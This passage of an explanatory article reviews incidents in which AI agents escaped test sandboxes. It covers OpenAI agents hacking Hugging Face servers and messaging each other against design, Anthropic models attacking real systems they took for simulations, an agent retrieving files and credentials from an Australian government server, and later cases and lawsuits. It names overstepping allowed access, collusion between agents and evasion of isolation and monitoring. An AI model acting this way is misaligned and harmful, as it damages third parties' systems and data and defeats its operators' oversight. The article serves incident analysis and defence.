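| Access granted | sandbox with no direct internet, but a service for installing packages | test machines that Anthropic believed were offline | web research for questions about published information |
| Harm | agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data | models got into three organisations' systems | model ran commands on a government server and retrieved internal files and credentials |
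| Setting that failed | network barrier and monitoring | network left open, with no live monitoring | probably network rules and monitoring |
| Route | tools | tools | tools |

In the Hugging Face case, the weak point was the package service, which had internet access and which all the sandboxes could reach. The agents exploited flaws in it that its maker hadn't known about. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

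OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff noticed in late May that agents had forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

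OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An agent that can't finish a task may keep looking for other ways to do it, so it helps to tell it that stopping is acceptable and to limit how long it can run. OpenAI also found that its production harness and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Text in the prompt can evidently help a lot, though even a small chance of an attack matters when thousands of agents are running. Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

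The models in Anthropic's tests reached the internet without escaping, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet and that they should break into a fictional company's machines. When they came across real machines, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The company acknowledges that checking the network before the tests and watching the logs during them could have helped.

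Of the three models, the oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company stands to benefit from that reading, but the open connection supports it. Anthropic also cautions against seeing a trend in three cases. The incidents give operators a reason not to rely on a model to judge whether it is in a simulation.

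The model that reached the Medicare site was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the answer and then took unauthorised actions. The site held aggregate statistics, separately from the systems that process individual claims, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, which suggests that these settings were at fault.

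OpenAI was slow to respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the access took place on 19 June, that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and that the company emailed the agency on 10 September. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. Checking logs while an agent is running is much cheaper than searching them afterwards. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about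 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and had notified more than 100 organisations.

In these accounts, the models acted through the commands and web requests that their tools allowed, then through weaknesses in the services those tools could reach. None of the accounts traces the route to a flaw in an inference engine or a parser. But OpenAI is moving software that attackers could compromise "while processing model outputs" into more isolated sandboxes. That description fits parsers, so the company seems to take parser flaws seriously too.

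### Cases since October

WorkOS, a company that sells login software to developers, reported that someone had copied customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher then came forward and said that an agent had left the sandbox during a test. The tool could be reached from the public internet until WorkOS removed that access. If the researcher's account is right, either a secure sandbox or a private sales tool could have prevented the copying.

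A case involving the research company Trajectory Labs is less well documented. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian retelling of a BleepingComputer report, the company told agents to find answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problem set. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. If the account is accurate, the agents again had an impossible task, a network connection and instructions that discouraged stopping.

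Outsiders can rarely tell which setting failed. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% named the exact model and version. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

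California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. IBTimes UK notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. One allegation is that an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until people intervened. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the allegation is true, either this alert was not among the most severe or the rule didn't work.

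An alert that stops the agent automatically would close that gap, though some of the stops would be false alarms. On a laptop, the user can interrupt or close the harness, but programs the agent has already started may keep running, so it is worth checking the list of running processes afterwards and restarting the computer if any are unfamiliar. Scheduled jobs remain after a restart, so the user needs to check those separately.
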